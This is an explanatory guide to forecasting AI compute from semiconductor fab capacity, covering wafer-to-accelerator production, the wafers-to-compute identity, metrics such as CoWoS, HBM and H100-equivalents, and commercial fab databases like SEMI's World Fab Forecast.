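# Tracking chip fabrication capacity to forecast AI compute

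## How fab output becomes AI compute

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are chip packages designed for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Very few factories, known as fabs, can make the parts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and three other companies make most of the memory that goes beside them. Forecasters can estimate how much AI compute the world can add, and how soon, by tracking what the fabs can produce.

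AI forecasters care about fab output because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training computation as AlexNet, the image-recognition system behind a breakthrough in 2012, according to a passage quoted in HumanProgress' *Training Computation of Notable AI Has Doubled Every Six Months*. Better algorithms and data also contributed, so compute is not a direct measure of ability, but outsiders can estimate it years ahead because chip supply expands slowly. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up (TSMC, 2026). By April the company had finished constructing its second Arizona fab, but it expected volume production only in the second half of 2027. A new manufacturing generation takes five to seven years to go from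 development to high volume, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC has quicker options, such as converting older tools to a newer generation, but they are limited to its existing floor space.

### From blank wafer to training run

Nvidia designs the B200, an accelerator from its Blackwell generation, but does not fabricate it. Like AMD, Google and Amazon, it hands a finished layout to TSMC. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or more, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*, and the engineers fit the design to one process node, meaning one generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names like 5 nm and 3 nm (N5 and N3 at TSMC), with smaller numbers for newer ones. In *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Wong and Plummer (2023) caution that manufacturers now use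 these nanometre figures as labels for successive generations. The labels are loose. For example, the B200 belongs to a "4 nm" tier that the research group Epoch AI counts as part of the N5 family.

Production begins with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. The fab works on the whole disc at once. Its machines deposit a thin layer of material, cover it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine light through a photomask, which works like a stencil for the circuit pattern. Developing the chemical opens gaps in it, and the fab etches away the material under those gaps. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer, first to build the transistors and then to build the metal wiring that connects them. The whole process takes hundreds of steps.

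In lithography, the printing stage, fabs print the finest patterns at the leading nodes with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The number of these machines can limit a fab's output. Before 3 nm chips reached volume production, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that each 3 nm wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures, so a fab with ten machines could process only about 15,000 wafers a month.

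A wafer stays in the fab for about three months, and often longer. The trade site EMSNow gives an industry average of 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, while SemiAnalysis put N5 at about three months and N3 well above that. Wafers spend most of that time waiting for machines that are busy with other wafers, according to EmbeddedRelated, a site for engineers. A fab could shorten the queues by starting fewer wafers, but it would produce less. Wafers that a fab starts in January therefore come out in April or May, and a forecaster who counts them as January's output will be a quarter early.

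Each finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies. Manufacturers test the dies and saw the wafer apart, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to four weeks in total. The share of dies that work, called the yield, is typically between 50% and 85% at advanced nodes. Yield falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Accelerator dies are very large, so one wafer gives only dozens of usable ones, and each B200 needs two.

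An accelerator also needs memory that can feed data fast enough to its logic dies, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by producing memory dies on separate wafers, stacking them and connecting the layers with vertical channels through the silicon. They stack the dies because HBM can sit along only two edges of the logic die, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The channels take up area. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of its ordinary memory designs, so HBM needs much more wafer area for the same amount of memory. The memory maker or its contractor packages and tests each stack before shipping it. Some diagrams wrongly show the stacking as part of the later packaging step, according to mkwsemiconductors' *Five Fun HBM Facts*. Memory production runs in parallel with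 logic wafer production and delays the accelerator only if the stacks arrive late.

TSMC then joins logic and memory using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It sets the dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that holds dense wiring, and attaches the assembly to a substrate that connects to the circuit board. Interposer production resembles ordinary wafer fabrication, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis*, and analysts count CoWoS capacity in wafers as well. A "wafer" in a CoWoS figure is a disc of interposers, and it supports a different number of accelerators than a logic wafer does. A failed package wastes the good dies and memory already attached to it.

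TSMC's Arizona fab makes Blackwell wafers at volume, but every die from it still crosses the Pacific for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. CoWoS, final assembly and final testing together take about eight weeks, based on Epoch AI's figures. The stages add up to roughly 22 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to finished accelerator, and EMSNow's figure of up to 26 weeks for a finished chip falls inside that range.

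Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta build the accelerators into servers and racks. The data centre's owner has to provide the rest. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* lists networking, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery and the building among the costs on top of the accelerator. This last stage has no standard duration, because racks can start running soon after delivery only if the hall and its power supply are ready. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC checks on the progress of its customers' customers' data centres, down to the racks, so that its chips do not end up in inventory. Once the racks are running, a developer can link thousands of accelerators and train a model on them for weeks or months.

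### The wafers-to-compute identity

The whole chain reduces to one multiplication:

**computing power added in a period = wafers made × share of them used for accelerators × working accelerators per wafer × operations per second per accelerator**

"Wafers" here means logic wafers. The figures below are invented, and round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Term | Invented value | Running result |
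|---|---|---|
| Wafers made in a quarter | 300,000 | 300,000 wafers |
| Share used for accelerators | 10% | 30,000 wafers |
| Working accelerators per wafer | 20 | 600,000 accelerators |
| Operations per second per accelerator | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second |

The figure in the first line is about the capacity of one very large site, since TSMC puts its "giga" fabs above 100,000 wafers a month. The figure in the third line comes from a separate calculation. If each wafer has room for 50 dies and 80% of them work, it yields 40 good dies, enough for 20 accelerators at two dies each. If 5% of packages then fail, 19 accelerators remain.

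Discussions of fab capacity focus mostly on wafer counts, but the wafer count is only one of four factors that are multiplied together, so errors in the others compound. An analyst who overestimates both the share and the accelerators per wafer by 20% will end up 44% too high, even with a perfect wafer count.

The share needs particular care because it can change without any new construction. Leading-edge fabs also make chips for phones, PCs and network equipment, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US accelerator designers used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. They could raise that figure by outbidding other customers. In the invented example, a rise from 10% to 20% would double the computing power added with no increase in wafers. The share also excludes wafers that serve AI but do not become accelerators.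 TSMC's 3 nm lines, for example, supply base dies for HBM, and its leading-edge nodes supply the ordinary processors that sit alongside accelerators in AI data centres.

A larger share adds compute only if there is enough memory and packaging. Suppose the 30,000 wafers give enough dies for 600,000 accelerators, but HBM is available for only 400,000. Then the quarter yields 400,000 accelerators, which add 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and the remaining dies go into storage. Applying the identity to logic wafers alone gives an upper limit in such a quarter.

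The last term depends on the chip and on the format of the numbers it handles. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and a chip usually does about twice as many per second when the numbers have half as many bits. A total that mixes 16-bit ratings for some chips with 8-bit ratings for others is therefore meaningless. Analysts usually use one format and express the result in H100-equivalents, multiples of the computing power of Nvidia's H100.

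### New chips and chips in use

The identity measures a flow, the computing power that new chips add in a month, quarter or year. The stock is the total computing power in place at a given moment. It grows by the flow and shrinks as owners retire old chips or chips break down.

Published figures include both flows and stocks, often in the same unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the flow of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's partner in making them, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) gives an estimated stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

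People most often confuse the stock of compute with the flow of new compute when they discuss growth rates. If a stock of 10 units gains 1 unit in one quarter and 2 in the next, with no retirements, the flow doubles while the stock grows from 11 to 13, or 18%. A headline that "AI compute doubled" could refer to the flow, but readers may think it means the stock. The two growth rates move closer together only when the flow has grown at a steady rate for long enough that recent chips make up most of the stock.

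Finished chips may also take a long time to enter use. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in inventory at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses in its model. Making them had taken logic wafers, HBM and packaging capacity, but they were not yet running in a data centre. They would appear in a count based on fab output but not in one based on sales.

### Computing power and training compute

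Computing power is a rate, in operations per second. Training compute is a total: all the operations that go into training one model. The step from one to the other requires a length of time and an allowance for the fact that chips never sustain their rated peak:

**training compute = number of accelerators × peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × seconds of training**

With invented numbers again, 10,000 accelerators that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that peak for 10 million seconds (about 116 days), perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The number of chips is plausible, since Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s, a generation older than the H100.

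Running the same chips for twice as long doubles the training compute without any additional fab output. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs. On those figures, a forecast based only on chip supply would miss about a third of the historical growth.

A training run also uses only part of the world's stock of accelerators. The stock is spread over many owners and sites, and companies divide their accelerators between training, research experiments and serving users. Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre in February 2025, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the time, and the world total passed 15 million within the following year. Fab output limits the total available for all these uses, but the share that goes into the largest training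 run depends on how the owners divide it.

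## Choosing what to measure

A forecaster can measure the supply of AI compute at many points, from chipmakers' spending on equipment to the accelerators their customers receive. A good measure rises and falls with AI compute, is visible to outsiders, and gives warning well before the compute arrives. No measure meets all three criteria. Chipmakers publish their equipment spending, which comes years before the chips, but much of it goes toward making phone processors, storage and other products unrelated to AI. Accelerator shipments track AI compute closely, but they give almost no warning because the chips already exist.

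The table compares the main candidates. Its last column gives the approximate time from the measured event to a finished accelerator.

| Measure | Moves with AI compute? | Can an outsider observe it? | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Weakly | Yes, in company accounts | One to several years |
| Total wafer starts per month | Hardly | In paid databases | 5–7 months |
| Capacity at 7 nm and below | Loosely | In paid databases, with gaps | 5–7 months |
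| Wafers at one node | Well, until designs move to another node | Mostly analysts' estimates | 5–7 months |
| EUV machines installed | Loosely | ASML reports sales, but not the number in each fab | About a year |
| CoWoS wafers per month | Closely | Mostly analysts' estimates | About two months |
| HBM in gigabytes | Closely | Mostly analysts' estimates | Two months or more |
| Accelerators shipped | Closely within one chip generation | Estimates from company accounts | None |
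| H100-equivalents | Yes, for peak arithmetic | Estimates from shipments | None |

Plans for new capacity give several years' notice, but *The chip landscape*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that companies delay, shrink and cancel planned fabs.

### Traps in wafer counts

The usual unit of fab capacity is wafer starts per month. The OECD defines it as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of chip type, yield or die size.

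Mixing wafer sizes is the easiest mistake to avoid. Older fabs use smaller wafers, so the OECD converts all capacity into 200 mm (8-inch) equivalents, while many industry figures count 300 mm wafers. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so one 300 mm wafer equals (300/200)² = 2.25 wafers of 200 mm. The OECD puts Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic at 1.55 million 200 mm equivalents a month. That is about 690,000 wafers of 300 mm, or roughly what seven of TSMC's giga fabs would process at 100,000 wafers each. Treating the OECD figure as a count of 300 mm wafers would make every number calculated from it 2.25 times too high.

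Installed capacity also differs from output. A fab equipped for 100,000 wafers a month that runs at 80% utilisation makes 80,000, and it could raise output by a quarter without installing another machine. New fabs often run far below their eventual capacity. The OECD paper counts a fab as in production from its "first silicon", the initial wafers that test whether the equipment and process work. High-volume production may not begin for another year or two.

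Node names are labels that a company can change without changing the fab. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", so anyone who sorted fabs by node name would have recorded a jump in 7 nm capacity. The OECD also found that commercial databases have inconsistent and incomplete node data for individual fabs.

Wafer counts also leave out die size and yield, so a fab's output of working dies can change while its wafer count stays the same. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 accelerator dies. If yield improves from 60% to 80%, monthly output rises from 360,000 good dies to 480,000. If the designer then doubles the area of the die, each wafer has room for about half as many, and a larger share of them will contain defects.

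### Industry-wide capacity and spending

SEMI, the global trade association for chip manufacturing, projected in June 2025 that total 300 mm capacity would grow by 7% a year and capacity at 7 nm and below by 14%. At those rates, total capacity doubles in about ten years and advanced capacity in a little over five. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

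Advanced capacity and AI compute sold are both rates of production, so their growth can be compared. If advanced capacity grows by 14% in a year and AI compute sold grows 2.5-fold, the other terms in the wafers-to-compute identity must together contribute a factor of about 2.2. Fabs can run closer to full capacity, accelerators can take a larger share of the wafers, each wafer can yield more accelerators, and each accelerator can perform more operations. Most of the growth therefore comes from terms that a capacity figure does not include. If both growth rates held for four years, advanced capacity would rise 1.7-fold and AI compute sold 39-fold.

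The published summaries of SEMI's updated October 2026 outlook deal mainly with spending and new sites. Spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs will rise 31% to $149 billion in 2026 and reach $227 billion by 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). SMM's *global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach 227 billion USD by 2029* adds that 13 new fabs or production lines will begin operating or ship their first silicon in 2026, and 23 in 2027. Chipmakers will also start building 20 more in 2026. These numbers are an early sign of new capacity, but they cover every kind of chip made on 300 mm wafers.

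These forecasts also change a lot between editions. In April, SEMI (2026) had forecast $133 billion for 2026 and $172 billion for 2029, so its figure for 2029 rose by almost a third in about six months. The type of survey matters too. SEMI's June 2026 edition forecast that spending on equipment for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, would grow by 29% in 2026. Two weeks later, SEMI's July 2026 forecast, which covers sales by equipment makers, put that growth at 39%.

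More spending does not always mean more wafers. The June edition projects that memory equipment spending will rise 29% in 2026, but that 300 mm memory capacity will grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. SEMI says that new technology and more complex processes, including HBM, slow the growth of effective capacity. Chipmakers spend part of the money on converting existing lines, which can improve the product without adding wafer starts. The total also includes flash memory for storage, so it is a poor guide to HBM.

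Dollar totals can also hide a shortage. In the July forecast, assembly and packaging equipment accounts for $6.7 billion, or 4%, of the $165.9 billion in 2026 sales. A shortfall in packaging could stop accelerators from shipping while barely changing the total.

Spending on the chips themselves is closer to AI compute, but it understates growth because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that a constant dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. Even with flat spending, the computing power bought each quarter would have grown by the same factor.

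### Nodes, EUV machines, packaging and memory

Measuring only capacity at 7 nm and below excludes the older chips that make up most of the industry's output. It still includes phone and PC processors, so a phone maker's order can raise the total without adding AI compute.

Counting wafers at a single node gives a closer estimate of AI compute, provided the analyst knows which chips use that node. N5-family wafers are a reasonable basis for estimating output of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses N3, so the N5 count could fall during the changeover while AI compute rises. If TSMC converts N5 tools to N3, an analyst who adds the new N3 capacity to an old N5 figure will count the converted tools twice.

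EUV machines are easier to count than wafers because only ASML makes them and each one is a large purchase. They must be in place before a fab can expand leading-edge production, so counting them gives forecasters early notice of new capacity. Converting machines to wafers is harder. SemiAnalysis' estimate of about 15,000 wafers a month for ten machines applies only to 3 nm. At a node with half as many exposures per wafer, the same machines could process about 30,000. Newer machines also process more wafers per hour, and memory makers buy EUV machines too, so worldwide sales do not translate directly into logic capacity.

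CoWoS capacity tracks AI compute more closely than any count of logic wafers because CoWoS is used mainly for accelerators. But the number of accelerators per CoWoS wafer depends on the size of the interposer. If a new accelerator needs an interposer with twice the area, each wafer yields about half as many packages, so TSMC could double its CoWoS capacity and still ship about the same number of accelerators. Those accelerators would probably be faster, so a forecaster needs to know both the package size and the chip's performance to convert CoWoS wafers into compute.

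HBM supply can be measured in three units, of which gigabytes are the most useful because a forecaster can divide them by the memory in each accelerator. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H100 has 80 GB, the H200 141 GB and the B200 180 GB. Therefore, 18 million GB is enough for 225,000 H100s, about 128,000 H200s or 100,000 B200s.

Using HBM wafers as the measure takes more steps, because the analyst has to know how many bits fit on a wafer, how many dies go into a stack and how many stacks work, and those values change with each HBM generation. Dollar figures combine quantity with price. HBM's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to an Epoch AI study summarised by PulseAugur. Larger memories and higher prices could each have raised that share, and the dollar figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

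Some accelerators have no HBM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's LPU. The LPU keeps its memory on the logic chip and can move data at 150 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B200. An HBM-based forecast would miss every LPU, so its error will grow if such designs gain market share.

### Accelerators and H100-equivalents

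Counting finished accelerators avoids most of these conversions, but accelerators differ too much in performance to add up directly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips made up more of the mix, which raised the average TPU from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. Counting only units would have missed that part of the growth.

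Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates the unit as follows:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second**

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding a million H200s, which have the same 8-bit peak as the H100, brings the total to 3.3 million.

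Both ratings have to be for dense operations, meaning that the chip processes every number. Manufacturers often also advertise a "sparse" rating, usually twice as high, which applies when the chip can skip a fixed share of zeros. An analyst who divides a sparse rating by the H100's dense one will usually get twice the correct answer.

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit performance because developers now use 8-bit formats widely for inference (running a trained model) and the major labs also train with them. The choice of format usually makes little difference, but it matters when only some chips support a format. For example, the B200 can run 4-bit operations at twice its 8-bit rate, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode. H100-equivalents don't include this extra speed.

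The totals are also uncertain because chip companies rarely disclose exact sales. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. These intervals are narrow enough to establish that compute is growing quickly, but a 10% difference between two companies could easily be estimation error.

Peak arithmetic leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored context of the conversation. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* describes a token as "a memory read with some math attached". If the data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35, and has 76% more memory, but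 it still counts as one H100-equivalent when measured by peak arithmetic.

Links between chips matter because developers split large models across many accelerators, which must constantly exchange results. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites an Epoch AI comparison of two Nvidia systems built with the same generation of silicon. One links 72 chips in a rack, and the other links them in groups of eight. Epoch AI estimates that each chip in the 72-chip system has about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a chip in the other.

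Utilisation, here the fraction of a chip's peak that its owner achieves, also depends on software and storage. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested one eight-chip server on real coding sessions. The server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour with a shared store for context it had already processed as it did without one. Without the store, 60% of the work of reading in context repeated earlier work. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had a reason to choose a favourable case, but the hardware was the same in both runs and would have the same H100-equivalent rating.

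### The Inference Performance Index

Peak arithmetic performance omits memory and communication between chips, among other things. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to compare hardware on these two factors as well as on operations per second.

A machine's inference capacity depends on its workload. Nexithon Technologies describes a benchmark result from the industry consortium MLCommons in which an Nvidia Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens a second while serving 1,536 requests at once, or 32 tokens a second for each user. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to about 800. An index that ranks chips by inference capacity therefore has to be based on a fixed workload.

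Epoch AI chose agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task and keeps returning to a large body of context. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in storage and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Epoch AI estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once, given its arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, links to other chips and support for low-precision numbers. It expresses the result in multiples of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip.

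On this workload, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 and 8 times that of an H200, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times theirs. The H200 scores about three times as high as the H100 on the index despite having the same peak speed, probably because it has more memory. If a model's parameters take up 60 GB on each chip, an H100 has 20 GB left for context and an H200 has 81 GB, four times as much.

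The same effect explains why the index grows faster than H100-equivalents. Suppose a company owns 100 H200s and buys 40 GB300s. Its 8-bit compute doubles, because each GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit compute of an H200. Its inference capacity rises from 100 H200s' worth to 420, because each GB300 counts as eight H200s.

The world's stock of chips changed in the same way, but less. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. According to iXBT, the comparison covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the 90% range for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1. By mid-2026, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but 50% of the peak compute. Per unit of peak compute, they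 had 2.7 times the inference capacity of the rest of the stock.

Extending the 4.6-fold rate into the future would probably overstate growth in the stock. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, and when additions grow more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth slows too. Epoch AI expects this slowdown. The gain per chip from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. The next step, to Nvidia's VR200, is a gain of only about 2.2 times per chip on the index.

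The index does not measure training capacity. It estimates what hardware could do and ignores how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. That error matters less for growth rates if it is similar across chips, but one test is not enough to show that. The index also assumes a very long context, which favours chips with large memories, so an index based on short chats might rank chips differently.

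### Matching the measure to the question

H100-equivalents are the best available unit for measuring how much AI compute exists or arrived last quarter. They also suit estimates of training compute, because the training formula starts from peak operations and applies utilisation separately. The Inference Performance Index is better for estimating how many AI agents the world's chips could run at once, as long as the forecaster treats the result as a model output.

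To forecast accelerator output over the next two or three quarters, an analyst needs figures for the supply of logic wafers at the relevant nodes, CoWoS wafers and gigabytes of HBM. The analyst converts each figure into the number of accelerators it could support and takes the lowest. Over two to five years, planned capacity at the leading nodes is the better starting point, and EUV deliveries help check whether fabs will have the machines to carry out their plans. Capital spending can show early that companies are expanding or cutting back, but it is too broad to convert into accelerators.

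Total wafer starts are useful for industrial policy, for example to compare countries' total chipmaking. In a forecast of AI compute, they mainly set an upper limit on how many wafers accelerator designers could buy.

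## Using the existing databases of fabs

The most detailed data on current and planned capacity come from commercial databases of individual fabs worldwide. SEMI sells the most comprehensive ones, according to *The chip landscape*, and the research firm TechInsights sells several others. A single-user licence costs thousands of dollars, so many forecasters use free summaries instead. The best summaries are based on the same commercial records and contain the same errors.

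### What a row contains

Each row in these databases describes one fab, or one production line within a fab. SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026) has columns for the owner, address, products, wafer size, node (which SEMI calls "geometry"), monthly capacity, status, construction and equipment costs, and the probability that a planned fab will go ahead. It also records the date of the last update and what changed. An older product page for SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* lists further columns for the dates of first equipment, first silicon and production. That database gives capacity, node and spending by quarter.

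The record below is invented, but its fields are typical.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Example Foundry Co. |
| Site | Fab 7, phase 2, Taiwan |
| Status | Equipping |
| Probability | 90% |
| Wafer size | 300 mm |
| Node | 3 nm |
| Product type | Logic, made for outside customers |
| First silicon | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Start of production | First quarter of 2027 |
| Capacity in each quarter of 2027 | 5,000; 12,000; 20,000; 30,000 wafers a month |
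| Full capacity | 30,000 wafers a month |
| Equipment spending in each quarter of 2026 | $1 billion; $2 billion; $3 billion; $3 billion |
| Last update | August 2026 |

The full-capacity figure is the easiest to misuse. The fab reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in the last quarter of 2027, so multiplying that rate by 12 overstates the year's output at 360,000 wafers. Multiplying each quarter's monthly rate by three and adding the results gives 201,000.

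The status field records the stage a fab has reached. SEMI's *Fab Reports* (2022) lists eight stages: planned, ground-breaking, construction, equipping, first silicon, volume production, upgrade or extension, and closed or for sale. Forecasters should treat "equipping" very differently from "planned", because an owner who is equipping a fab has already paid for the building and is buying the machines.

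The probability field is SEMI's estimate of how likely a project is to happen, and its public summaries have used it in different ways. A 2016 table included only projects with a probability of 60% or higher, according to I-Connect007's *Equipment Spending Up*. I-Connect007's *Fabs Valued at Nearly $50 Billion to Start Construction in 2020* reported separate SEMI totals for fabs due to start construction that year: high-probability projects would add 650,000 wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents, and low-probability ones another 500,000. Together they would add 1.15 million only if every project went ahead. If the first group had an 80% chance and the second 40% (invented figures), the expected addition would be 720,000.

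Weighting by probability works well for a total over many projects but poorly for a single site. The example fab, with a 90% chance of being built, counts as 27,000 wafers instead of 30,000, but in the end it will either be built or not. A forecast that depends heavily on that fab therefore needs a version for each outcome.

### The commercial databases

SEMI's analysts calculate their totals from individual projects. They collect company filings, capital spending plans, investor presentations and production schedules, then fill the gaps with "best-educated estimates" (SEMI, *World Fab Forecast*, 2026). They also interview companies and visit fabs (SEMI, 2025), and the older product page mentions up to 50 inquiries a week.

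SEMI's *Equipment Related Forecast Definitions* explains that the analysts then compare their spending figures with a survey of equipment sales. This comparison can reveal an error in total spending, but it is a weak test of any single row, because the total still matches if the analysts assign $1 billion too much to one fab and $1 billion too little to another.

SEMI sells the data in several forms. World Fab Watch is the cheapest and gives a snapshot of the previous quarter, including future projects and their probabilities. World Fab Forecast adds quarterly history and forecasts for 2025 to 2027. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) covers fewer fabs but extends further, with detailed forecasts to 2029 and an outline to 2031. It suits AI forecasting best, because all of today's advanced logic and memory fabs use 300 mm wafers. SEMI also offers FabView, a website version updated daily.

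TechInsights' competing product, 300mm Watch, covers active, planned and inactive fabs from 2010 to 2030 and records which ones can use EUV, according to the company's *Global 300mm Fab Capacity Trends and Strategic Outlook* (2025). *The chip landscape* reports that TechInsights estimates how each fab's capacity is split between nodes, whereas SEMI gives one node per fab.

TechInsights also provides the Semico Fab Database, which the OECD used alongside 300mm Watch because 300mm Watch leaves out fabs that use smaller wafers. According to Semico, an edition from about 2014 included more than 330 companies and institutions. TechInsights' *Manufacturing Database (June 2025)* (2025) describes a newer product that gives both production and capacity by node and fab, so subscribers can calculate utilisation, which most fab databases omit. At launch, it covered only some companies.

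For packaging, SEMI and the consultancy TechSearch International publish a separate database of assembly and test sites. They contact companies directly where they can and check the answers against websites and public disclosures, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database, 2026 Edition* (2026). The 2026 edition added fields for silicon interposers, which CoWoS uses, and for the markets each site serves. SEMI (2026) reported that more than 170 sites list AI and high-performance computing among their markets. The published list of fields includes no capacity figure, so a forecaster can use the database to find sites that might package accelerators, but not to estimate how many they can package.

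The table gives 2026 prices for one user who is not a SEMI member.

| Database | Scope | Period covered | Updates | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Fab Watch | More than 1,600 fabs | Previous quarter | Quarterly | $4,350 per edition; $6,250 a year |
| World Fab Forecast | 1,612 fabs and lines | 2025–2027 | Quarterly | $5,600 per edition; $11,100 a year |
| 300mm Fab Outlook | 424 fabs and lines | 2024–2029, outline to 2031 | Quarterly | $7,200 per edition; $14,400 a year |
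| 300mm Watch | More than 300 fabs | 2010–2030 | Quarterly | No public price |
| Assembly & Test Facility Database | More than 820 sites | Current sites | Yearly | $11,000 per edition |

A single edition of SEMI's 300mm Fab Outlook goes out of date quickly. Between early June 2026 and the third-quarter edition, SEMI updated 163 of its 424 records, or about 38%.

The number of facilities listed in a database is a poor measure of growth in capacity. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) listed 1,622 facilities in its second-quarter edition and 1,612 in its third, although the number of future facilities rose from 146 to 150 and SEMI still expected total capacity to grow. In *300mm Fab Outlook*, the additions and closures don't fully explain the change in the total. The June edition listed 413 facilities, according to EMSNow. Fourteen additions and one closure should have brought the total to 426,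 but the listed total was 424. Analysts may have merged or reclassified a few lines, which changes the count without changing the number of wafers the industry can make.

### What is available free

The OECD's *The chip landscape* is the best free source on capacity, although it gives totals for economies, not individual fabs. It counts 48 fabs that can make advanced logic, which it defines as below 20 nm, and puts their average capacity at 72,000 wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents. Multiplying the two gives about 3.5 million a month, or roughly 1.5 million 300 mm wafers. In 200 mm equivalents, it puts US capacity at 0.84 million wafers a month, with 0.62 million more planned or under construction, and Taiwan's at 1.55 million, with 0.47 million more on the way. If every project went ahead, US capacity would grow by about 74% and Taiwan's by 30%.

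These totals set only a loose upper limit on capacity for AI chips, because they count a 14 nm fab the same as a 3 nm one. The OECD also publishes capacity by node range. One range covers everything below 6 nm. The next runs from 6 nm to just under 22 nm, and most of the capacity in that range is for memory, so adding up the ranges doesn't give logic capacity at 7 nm and below.

The OECD's breakdown by chip type counts a fab's entire capacity under every type the fab can make, so a fab with 40,000 wafers a month that can produce both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each category. Adding the categories together would overstate world capacity. This double counting barely affects AI logic, since 96% of the fabs that can make advanced logic make nothing else. The breakdown also leaves out 375 fabs that the OECD could not assign to any type.

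The free *Supply Chain Explorer* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory shows which companies and countries supply each step of advanced chip production, from lithography machines to chemicals. It is useful for finding steps that depend on one or two suppliers. It has no capacity figures or fab locations. It assigns each company's market share to the country where its parent is headquartered, so production at TSMC's Arizona fab would count as Taiwanese. Most of the data are from 2024, but some are from 2019 or 2022.

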